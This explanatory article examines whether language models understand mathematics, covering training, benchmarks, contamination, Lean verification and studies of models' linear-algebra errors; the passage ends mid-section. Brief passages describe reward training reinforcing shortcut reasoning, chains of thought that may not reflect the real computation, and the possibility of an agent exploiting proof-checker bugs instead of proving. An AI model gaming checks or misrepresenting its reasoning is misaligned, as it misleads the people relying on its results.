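# Do language models understand mathematics or match surface patterns?

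## Language models and mathematics

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them for mathematics ranging from school homework to research, and researchers disagree about whether the models' correct answers show understanding. Some think the models match surface patterns, which are regularities in wording, notation, numbers or layout that tend to accompany an answer but do not make it correct. Others think the models do understand mathematics, though unevenly, and a third group holds that understanding takes more than solving problems.

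### Training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "discontinuity" into "dis", "contin" and "uity" (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Prove that pi", for example, the older model GPT-2 gives the highest probability to "is". A further step picks one token, often the most probable, and adds it to the text, and then the computation repeats.

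In the first stage, pretraining, developers measure how badly the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. If the model gave the correct next token probability *p*, the usual measure of error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls. Each update shifts the parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average error *D*, replacing θ with θ − λ∇*D*, where λ is a small step size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

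This stage of training rewards predicting text accurately, whether or not the text is true, and that includes predicting mistakes that many students make. But the last line of a worked calculation is usually right, so a model that could calculate would predict better. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns to calculate or to imitate.

The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that this encourages the model to follow instructions. For mathematics, an example may consist of a question, an expert's reasoning and a final answer, and the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer token by token.

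Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and they make the successful ones more probable. Many mathematics problems have a known answer, so a simple program can check the responses. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on such checkable answers as the dominant way to turn a pretrained model into one that reasons at length.

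The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in a very pure form for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipping supervised fine-tuning altogether. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had the model write 16 responses to each question. A rule compared each final answer with the known one, and a second reward went to responses that kept to the required format. The training then scored each response against the rest of its group:

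*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1 each, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format reward), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right response scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing to the update. During this training, the model's score on a set of competition problems from 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

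The rule does not depend on how the model reached its answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky one earn the same reward. Over thousands of questions, sound methods should succeed more often than luck, but a shortcut that worked on every training question would earn as much reward as a sound method.

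### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that it helps because it gets around a limit of the network, which computes each token in a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. The model can write a partial result, use it as input for the next token, and continue for as long as the problem requires.

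A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example. Its responses grew longer during training and began to include checks, second attempts and alternative approaches that its developers had not explicitly taught. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its responses.

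The gain from a chain of thought can be very large. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the non-reasoning model OLMo 2 Instruct scored 0.9% on a 2025 high-school competition, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 78.1%. Their pretraining also differed, so the chain of thought does not explain the whole gap. Still, a non-reasoning model's failure is poor evidence about a reasoning model.

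A chain of thought may not show how the model got its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which the answer sometimes stayed the same after researchers paraphrased the stated reasoning, cut it short or planted errors in it. They propose a test that changes a step on which the solution depends and checks whether the answer changes too. If it does not, the text reveals little about the underlying computation. They also cite researchers who think many such tests are too strict, because a hint can influence the reasoning without being named in it.

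### Standard tests and contamination

Five tests turn up again and again in this literature:

- GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic and end in a number.
- MATH is a collection of problems from American high-school competitions, each with a short final answer.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
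- The Putnam competition is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve hard problems that call for written proofs.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for some of the world's best high-school students, who write full proofs for six problems.

A model can get full marks on GSM8K, MATH and AIME with a broken argument, since only the final answer counts. Early claims about mathematical reasoning relied heavily on these tests because they are cheap to run and grading them takes little judgement. They have also become easy for models. Olmo 3.1 Think, a fairly small open model from late 2025, scored 96.2% on MATH. Models took a little longer to do well in proof contests. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025. The Lean FRO,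 which develops the proof checker Lean, lists the AxiomProver system as having solved 8 of 12 Putnam problems during the December 2025 competition.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It makes a high score less meaningful because it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish it from a milder problem they call task contamination, in which the training data contain many problems of the same kind but not the test questions themselves. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to work out the next one, while a model that has seen ten thousand may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

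Contamination also distorts research on training. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which the test questions were already in a model's training data, and rewards unrelated to correctness then raised scores as much as rewards for correct answers. To avoid this problem, they published all their training data and removed overlaps with the test questions. Another remedy is to write new questions. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge set ten research-level problems that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to be in any training data. AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of them within a week.

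### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Mathematicians like it partly for Mathlib, a large library of formally verified mathematics on which new proofs can build, as Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains. A very small proof in Lean looks like this:

`example : 17 * 24 = 408 := rfl`

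The part before `:=` states the claim, and `rfl` is the proof, which works because both sides compute to the same value. If 408 is changed to 409, Lean rejects the line. Long proofs work the same way, with many more steps and rules. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

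All of this depends on a small trusted program, the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a short burst of bugs came to light in the kernel and other proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independent checkers, and Breitner built a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

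The link between the code and the English theorem is weaker. Lean checks the statement someone typed in, and people have to make sure it is the one they meant. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined what that code established in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had supplied the code with the papers without claiming that it stated their main theorems.

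The label "checked in Lean" is strong evidence that a proof is correct once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and run the checkers. It doesn't show how the proof was produced, because Lean accepts a valid proof from any source.

### What a correct answer may rest on

A model or a person can find that 17 × 24 = 408 by recalling the answer, matching a template, following a general procedure, or understanding why the procedure works.

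A language model can answer some multiplication questions by recall, without doing arithmetic. The line "17 × 24 = 408" occurs in printed multiplication tables, and a model may reproduce it. Such memorisation does not help with 1,709 × 2,413 unless the training data also contains that product.

Template matching means recognising a problem as a familiar type and applying that type's usual steps without checking that they fit. For example, a common trick for multiplying a number by 17 is to take 20 times the number and subtract 3 times the number. For 17 × 24, this gives 480 − 72 = 408. A solver who applies the same steps to 18 × 24, which looks almost identical, gets 408 again, but the right answer is 432.

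Long multiplication is a general procedure that works for any two whole numbers. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, you add 7 × 24 = 168 and 10 × 24 = 240 to get 408. Many schoolchildren carry out the procedure without error but have no idea why the second row moves one place to the left.

The reason is that multiplication distributes over addition:

17 × 24 = (10 + 7)(20 + 4) = 200 + 40 + 140 + 28 = 408

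Someone who understands why 17 × 24 can be calculated in parts can break up the numbers in other ways, such as 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408. They can also find the faulty line in another person's working and extend the idea to algebra, where (x + 7)(2x + 4) = 2x² + 18x + 28, which is 408 when x = 10.

A marker who sees only "408" cannot tell which of these happened. Asking for products of very large numbers can rule out recall, and asking for 18 × 24 can reveal the misapplied trick. It is much harder to tell whether a model understands why the procedure works or is only following it, because the model could recall an explanation as easily as the product. Every algebra textbook contains the distributive law, for example. A better test would require the model to apply its explanation to a problem that the textbook wording doesn't fit.

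In practice the four also mix, since long multiplication involves recalling facts such as 7 × 4 = 28. Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish memorisation, "comprehension" and reasoning. By "comprehension" they mean learned association between tokens, which is much less than understanding, and by reasoning they mean a step-by-step search whose length depends on the problem. They too conclude that these cannot be told apart by final answers. Their scheme has no separate category for knowing why a method works, which is what much of the dispute over understanding is about.

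### Three questions about a proof

Public debate about AI and mathematics conflates three questions: whether a proof is correct, whether people understand it, and whether the model that wrote it understands it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that a proof can be verified before people understand it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities settled the question of correctness by certifying, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the statement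 was the right one and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof. People do not yet understand the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Human understanding matters in its own right. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, told Quanta Magazine that AI could deprive mathematicians of their direct experience of it. But whether people can follow a model's proof reveals little about whether the model understands mathematics, which needs separate evidence. In January 2023, ChatGPT gave a correct proof of a standard inequality about integrals. Any mathematician can follow that proof, but the model could have picked it up from a textbook. Neither the length nor the correctness of the Riemann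 proof shows whether Claude understood the mathematics.

Frieder and colleagues show that ChatGPT failed first-year exercises. For example, as a function continuous at exactly one point, it offered one that is continuous everywhere except at that point. In 2026, AI systems refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. AI systems also proved the Riemann hypothesis that year.

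## Correct definitions and wrong applications in linear algebra

Linear algebra is the study of vectors and the equations that connect them. Most science and engineering students take a course in it, and much of the course consists of learning definitions and using them. In June 2023, three lecturers at the Jerusalem College of Technology reported that ChatGPT could state such definitions precisely and then misapply them in the same conversation (Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches, 2023, *ChatGPT may excel in States Medical Licensing Examination but falters in basic Linear Algebra*). They wanted to know whether the chatbot could teach their subject, or at least assist a teacher, so they asked it the kinds of question their course covers and checked its reasoning as well as its final answers.

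### Vector spaces and polynomials

A vector space is a collection of objects, called vectors, that you can add and multiply by numbers, under the usual rules of algebra, without leaving the collection. One example is ℝ³, whose vectors are lists of three real numbers, such as (1, 2, 3).

To form a linear combination of some vectors, you multiply each one by a number and add the results. The span of a set of vectors is the collection of all their linear combinations. In ℝ³, for example, the span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is the plane of all vectors whose third entry is 0.

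Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Equivalently, a linear combination of them equals zero only when every multiplier is 0. A basis is a linearly independent set that spans the whole space. A space usually has many bases, but they all contain the same number of vectors. This number is the dimension of the space, which is 3 for ℝ³.

Polynomials form vector spaces too. Every polynomial of degree at most 4 has the form *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴, so you can write it as a list of its five coefficients. The polynomial 3 + 2*x* − *x*⁴ becomes (3, 2, 0, 0, −1). Adding two polynomials adds their lists, and multiplying a polynomial by a number multiplies its list by that number. Any question about span, independence or bases therefore has the same answer for these polynomials as for the corresponding lists in ℝ⁵. In particular,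 the space of these polynomials has dimension 5.

### The four polynomials

Bagno and his co-authors first asked for the dimension of the space of polynomials of degree at most *n*. ChatGPT correctly answered *n* + 1. They then asked whether these four polynomials form a basis of the space of polynomials of degree at most 4:

1 − *x*,  *x* − *x*²,  *x*² − *x*³,  *x*⁴ − *x*³

They expected ChatGPT to reject the set immediately, since a five-dimensional space cannot have a basis of four vectors. Instead, it wrote a long answer, full of equations and references to definitions, that concluded the set was a basis and included a supposed proof that the four polynomials span the space.

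There is another way to see the error, without knowing the dimension. All four polynomials equal 0 at *x* = 1, so every linear combination of them does too. The constant polynomial 1 does not, so it lies outside their span. The same argument works for the lists:

(1, −1, 0, 0, 0)
(0, 1, −1, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 1, −1, 0)
(0, 0, 0, −1, 1)

The entries of each list add up to 0, so the entries of any linear combination do too. The constant 1 corresponds to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose entries add up to 1. This is the same argument as setting *x* = 1 in the polynomials, which adds up their coefficients.

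The lecturers then led ChatGPT through the argument step by step. It answered that the space has dimension 5, that 1, *x*, *x*², *x*³, *x*⁴ is a basis, and that all bases of a space have the same number of elements. When they pointed out the contradiction, it withdrew its earlier answer. ChatGPT could state every necessary fact when asked, but had not used those facts to answer the original question.

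### Errors elsewhere in the course

ChatGPT's proof that the dimension is *n* + 1 was incomplete because it showed only that the *n* + 1 polynomials 1, *x*, …, *x*ⁿ span the space. A spanning set can contain superfluous vectors. If you add 1 + *x* to the set, it still spans the space, and the same argument would give a dimension of *n* + 2. A complete proof must also show that 1, *x*, …, *x*ⁿ are linearly independent, which is true because a polynomial that is zero for every *x* has only zero coefficients.

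Another question started from three linearly independent vectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ in an unspecified space, and asked whether *v*₁ + *v*₂, *v*₂ + *v*₃ and *v*₃ are independent as well. The standard method is to set a linear combination equal to zero and collect terms:

*a*(*v*₁ + *v*₂) + *b*(*v*₂ + *v*₃) + *cv*₃ = *av*₁ + (*a* + *b*)*v*₂ + (*b* + *c*)*v*₃ = 0

Since the original vectors are independent, *a*, *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* must all be 0. Hence *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, and the new vectors are independent. ChatGPT explained the method well and reached the right conclusion, but it wrongly expanded the left side as *av*₁ + 2*bv*₂ + *cv*₃. It then stated that *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, retracted this, claiming that it had 2*b* = 0 and 2*c* = 0 instead, and then restated it.

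ChatGPT also failed on ordinary lists of three numbers. After defining span precisely, it answered that (1, 2, 3) lies in the span of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). This is impossible because both spanning vectors have 0 as their third entry. It correctly reduced the problem to (*a* + *b*, *b*, 0) = (1, 2, 3), but then solved for *a* and *b* using the first two entries and ignored the third, which requires 0 = 3.

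It made a similar mistake with a system of three equations:

*x* − *y* + *z* = 0
2*x* + 2*y* − *z* = 0
*x* − *y* − *z* = 0

ChatGPT added the first and third equations to get *x* = *y*, substituted this into the second to get *z* = 4*x*, and used the first again to get *y* = 5*x*. These steps are correct, and *x* = *y* and *y* = 5*x* together force *x*, *y* and *z* to be 0. But ChatGPT dropped *x* = *y* and answered that the system has infinitely many solutions, with *y* = 5*x* and *z* = 4*x* for any *x*. Checking one case would have exposed the error, because with *x* = 1, *y* = 5 and *z* = 4, the left side of the second equation is 8, not 0.

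ChatGPT got some answers right. It correctly proved the dimension theorem for linear transformations, a standard result of the course, and explained well why (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) do not span ℝ³.

### Reruns

Bagno and his co-authors asked GPT-4, which was then the newer model, some of their questions. Its first answer about the three equations was that the first and third were identical, which they are not. When they repeated the question in the same session, it gave correct answers in different styles and then another wrong one.

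GPT-4 was just as inconsistent on whether the rows of an invertible matrix are always linearly independent, which they are. Its first answer gave a sound argument from determinants, and its second was vague. Its third apologized for the earlier "error" and claimed that the rows need not be independent, based on a miscalculated determinant. ChatGPT's retraction on the four polynomials is weak evidence that it had followed the argument, because GPT-4 retracted a true statement just as readily.

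GPT-4 did better on a question about subspaces. A subspace is a part of a vector space that is itself a vector space, so adding its vectors or multiplying them by numbers always gives vectors inside it. The pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0 are not a subspace of ℝ², because multiplying (1, 2) by −1 gives a pair outside the set. The older ChatGPT correctly answered that the set was not a subspace, but it gave false reasons and also answered that (1, 2) does not belong to the set. GPT-4 got both points right.

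Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches returned to their questions in a second paper, *ChatGPT in Linear Algebra* (2024), and found large improvements within a year, although some of the questions they printed there differ slightly from the originals.

| Question | ChatGPT, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | Newer ChatGPT, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the four polynomials a basis? | Wrong | No rerun reported | Right, with a false remark (last polynomial now *x*³ − *x*⁴) |
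| Is (1, 2, 3) in the span? | Wrong | No rerun reported | Right |
| Are the sums of *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ independent? | Right, with faulty working | No rerun reported | Right (similar set) |
| Three equations | Wrong, then right | Varied | Right (different system) |
| Pairs with *x*, *y* ≥ 0 | False reasons | Right | Right |
| Rows of an invertible matrix | Right, with faulty proof | Varied | No rerun reported |

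The false remark was that the set contained no polynomial of degree 4. When challenged, ChatGPT corrected this and gave an answer that the lecturers labelled correct and complete. But in that answer it also stated that the four polynomials could be a basis of the space of polynomials of degree at most 3. That space has dimension 4, so the number of polynomials fits, but *x*³ − *x*⁴ has degree 4 and does not belong to it.

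ChatGPT made new errors on new questions. When asked for a one-to-one linear map from ℝ² to ℝ³ (one that never sends two different vectors to the same place), it answered that none exists, but (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y*, 0) is one. It argued that a map from a two-dimensional space cannot fill a three-dimensional one. This is true and means that the map can't reach every vector in ℝ³, but the map can still be one-to-one.

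ChatGPT also gave the wrong reason why the pairs with *xy* ≥ 0 do not form a subspace. It said that multiplying by a number can lead outside the set. That was the right reason for the pairs with *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0, but it is false here, since multiplying both *x* and *y* by *c* multiplies *xy* by *c*², which is never negative. The set is not a subspace because (1, 2) and (−2, −1) belong to it but their sum, (−1, 1), does not.

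### Visual patterns or bad algebra?

Bagno and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT seemed to rely on "visual patterns" more than on comprehension. They did not define the phrase, but ChatGPT was working with text, so they presumably meant something like surface patterns and template matching. The one-to-one map is a good example of template matching, because ChatGPT used a standard argument for a related question. The set with *xy* ≥ 0 may be another. In the polynomial questions, the lecturers noticed that ChatGPT used much the same method and explanations as it did for lists of numbers, then made mistakes in the equations.

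A simpler explanation for several of the errors is that ChatGPT was bad at algebra. A student who understands independence can still write 2*bv*₂ by accident. Weak algebra less easily explains the error with the four polynomials, because someone who knows that the dimension is 5 only has to count them. It also doesn't explain the span question, where ChatGPT wrote down an impossible equation and carried on.

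The study can't settle which explanation is right. The lecturers chose a small number of questions and collected only one or a few answers to most of them. GPT-4 gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, so a single failure shows that a model is unreliable but not that it lacks the concept. To measure reliability, the lecturers would have needed to ask each question many times and report how often the answer was right.

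The study also had no controls. ChatGPT failed the span question and the three equations, which involve only lists of three numbers, so the study does not show that it could handle ℝⁿ but not abstract spaces. The lecturers did draw this contrast for questions about independence. A cleaner test would have given ChatGPT the four polynomials in one conversation and their coordinate lists in another. If it had succeeded only with the lists, that would have tied the failure to the notation. Researchers have since run tests with equivalent representations, and later benchmarks such as LinAlg-Bench examine linear algebra more systematically.

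In their second paper, Bagno and colleagues added that the errors should surprise nobody, because the software works from statistics and not from reasoning. Their transcripts do not test this assumption about how the model works. But they do support the conclusion that, in 2023, a correct definition from ChatGPT was poor evidence that it could apply the definition.

### Students make related mistakes

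In a final exam at a New Zealand university, 438 undergraduates solved two systems of equations in five unknowns and judged whether each set of solutions was a subspace of ℝ⁵. Most of them solved the equations correctly. Over 90% correctly judged that the first set was a subspace, but only about 10% correctly judged that the second was not. About a third thought it was enough that the solutions were vectors in ℝ⁵. By the same reasoning, any line in the plane would be a subspace, but a line that misses the origin is not.

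Students also have trouble with abstract spaces. In *Evaluating Students' Understanding of the Matrix Representation of Linear Transformations*, Wu (2025) studied advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students. Many could do the calculations but confused vectors with their coordinates, and they struggled with polynomial spaces and unusual bases. For example, the polynomial 1 − *x* has the coordinates (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) relative to the basis 1, *x*, *x*², *x*³, *x*⁴, but the same polynomial has the coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) relative to a basis whose first member is 1 − *x*.

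So a wrong answer about a subspace or a polynomial basis is not in itself a sign of mere pattern matching, unless the many students who give wrong answers are also merely matching patterns. But ChatGPT recited the formal definitions fluently and made mistakes in the calculations, while the students mostly calculated well and seldom used the definitions. *Subspace in linear algebra* (Wawro, Sweeney and Rabin, 2011) reports interviews with eight undergraduates, whose first descriptions of a subspace were often far from the formal definition. The students in New Zealand were also consistent in their mistakes. Where their reasoning was visible, each applied the same idea to both questions, whereas GPT-4 changed its answer to a single question within a session.

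### Potemkin understanding

The difference between human and machine mistakes is central to a larger study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues named the gap between stating and using a concept after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. They began by asking why exams work for people, given that an exam samples only a tiny part of a subject. They argued that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

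They made this precise as follows. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns each string in *X* the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that is enough to establish human understanding:

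if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A language model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but differs from it elsewhere. Such a model passes a test that no person could pass without understanding the concept. An exam designed for people is therefore guaranteed to be a valid test of a language model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

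Taken literally, the definition does not separate a misunderstanding from a careless error, because one slip on one string makes *f* differ from *f*\*. It also assumes that a model has a single fixed interpretation, which GPT-4's changing answers call into question. In practice, the argument depends on how often models fail and in what way.

To measure this, Mancoridis and her co-authors chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define each concept, then to decide whether given examples fitted it, produce an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. All the models were from 2024 or early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model.

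The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the potemkin rate was 0.55, but this figure is twice the actual error rate, so that a model guessing at random would score 1. The models got about 28% of those questions wrong. (The main table of the published paper gives the overall rate as 0.44, but the rates for the individual models average 0.55, which is also the figure in the appendix.)

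Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, is the closest of the three subjects to linear algebra. The table shows how often each model failed in game theory after giving a correct definition, with the classification figures converted back to plain error rates.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 31% |
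| GPT-4o | 25% | 78% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 78% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27% | 100% | 51% |

The generation figures are rough because each model produced only one example for each of nine concepts. The extra conditions may also have caused some failures. For a symmetric game, in which the players' payoffs mirror each other, one condition required all the numbers in the payoff table to be different. Read literally, that is impossible, since every payoff of one player must also appear as a payoff of the other.

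In one of the paper's examples, from geometry, GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides 7 and 2, it answered 4. This is wrong because 4 + 2 is less than 7, and the length has to be between 5 and 9. However, the prompt asked for only the number, so GPT-4o could not write out a chain of thought.

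The researchers also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. The two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for o3-mini, which are reasoning models. So a finding that seems to apply to language models in general may depend heavily on the type of model.

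A further, automated test gave less encouraging results for reasoning models. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade them. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases overall, and in 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and her co-authors regard this as a lower bound on the true rate of misunderstanding, since a mismatch means either the answer or the grade was wrong, and the grader will miss some errors. But the test can also count a badly written question or a failed attempt at a wrong answer as a misunderstanding.

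### Objections and missing retests

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, disputes the assumption that people who can define a concept understand it, because students often memorise definitions to pass exams. The New Zealand exam supports this objection. Fifteen students cited the rules for adding vectors and multiplying them by numbers, then misapplied the rules to the second set. This behaviour is very close to what Mancoridis and her co-authors call "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give".

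They could reply that a definition alone is not a keystone for subspaces, and that a proper test would include some applications. They tried something like this with their own concepts, requiring four correct classifications as well as a definition. Their measure of understanding rose from 0.19 to 0.40, so the longer test still poorly predicted how a model would do on further questions.

The post also criticizes the study for having no human comparison group. This is the study's most serious omission, since its central claim is that models fail in ways people do not. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the tasks. The 40% failure rates therefore show a large gap between defining a concept and applying it, but they do not show that the gap is unique to models.

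The post's third objection is that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled, so it puts those failures at about 20% instead of 40%. Even with the lower numbers, its author accepted the results as some evidence that language models generalise poorly.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either study on models from late 2025 or 2026. The strongest current models would very probably pass the 2023 linear algebra questions, given what they can now prove. But those questions have been public for more than three years, so contamination could explain part of a good result. A useful retest would need new polynomials and vectors.

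The nearest recent test is about software engineering. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered the definitions of technical terms and asked models whether they were correct. All the models missed the problem in 69 of the altered definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One such definition described a standby component that switches on when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. Sometimes a model mentioned the flaw in its chain of thought but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the usual definition outweighed the model's own analysis. Spotting a missing phrase is a different skill from applying a concept, but the result suggests that writing out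 a chain of thought does not always make a model check what a definition states.

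## The case for pattern matching

The lecturers who tested ChatGPT on linear algebra suspected that it relied on patterns, but they could not confirm this with their questions. Other researchers have predicted which errors a pattern matcher should make and then tested for them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, base their predictions on how the model was trained. They regard a language model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Such a system learns which steps usually follow which. Its training data contains many thousands of examples of some kinds of problem and hardly any of others, so it should do better on common problems than on rare ones, even when the two are equally difficult.

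### What would refute it

McCoy and colleagues support this with Bayes' rule. A model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In an exact calculation, only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a network only estimates that factor, and it usually gives some probability to several wrong answers. The second factor, which measures how common the output is as a piece of text, then makes the more common answers more likely.

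This account predicts that models should be less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones, less accurate when the right answer is an improbable string, and somewhat less accurate when the question is improbable. These predictions are comparative, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly did not claim that models are incapable of rare tasks, so one success on an unusual problem would not refute them. Equal accuracy on common and rare versions of a task would count against their account, provided the task is hard enough that the model still makes mistakes, because perfect scores on both versions could hide a difference.

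Yousefzadeh and Cao (2023) held a much cruder version of this view. In *Large Language Models' Understanding of Math*, they concluded that GPT-4 could only "reproduce, rephrase, and polish the mathematical proofs that it has seen before". GPT-4 had failed to write Lean proofs of simple statements whose proofs they could not find on the web, such as that no whole number has the square 27. On two other statements it failed in June 2023 and did better in October, and they suggested that the proofs might have reached its sources in the meantime. This reasoning makes the claim very hard to refute, because it treats failures as a lack of understanding and attributes successes to leaked proofs. Even so, Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample to lookup as a general account, because there was no existing proof to copy.

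In a subtler version of the pattern-matching view, the model stores pieces of reasoning and recombines them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Suppose a learner sees that 2 × 6 + 5 and 3 × 4 + 5 both equal 17. It may infer that "2 × 6" and "3 × 4" are interchangeable. If it has also seen 2 × 6 + 9 = 21, it can answer 3 × 4 + 9 without multiplying.

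In their definition, two fragments are functionally equivalent if they give the same result in at least *k* shared contexts and never give different results. The coverage of a training set is everything the learner can reach from the training examples by swapping equivalent fragments. Pattern matching is generalisation inside the coverage. A learner that reliably succeeds outside it must be using something else, such as an algebraic law.

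They trained small networks on random tables of 50 symbols, where no such law could help. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, 1 in 50. Inside it, the networks learned an answer faster and more reliably when more shared contexts supported the swap. These networks had only patterns to learn, so the experiment does not show that a large model trained on real mathematics works the same way. It does show how the subtler view could be proved wrong, at least in principle, though working out the coverage for a commercial model would require its training data.

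### Common and rare problems

The first large study of frequency used a model with public training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each whole number occurs in the 800 gigabytes of text behind GPT-J-6B, a small open model. They then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and compared the most common tenth of the first numbers with the least common tenth:

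Δ = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the least common tenth

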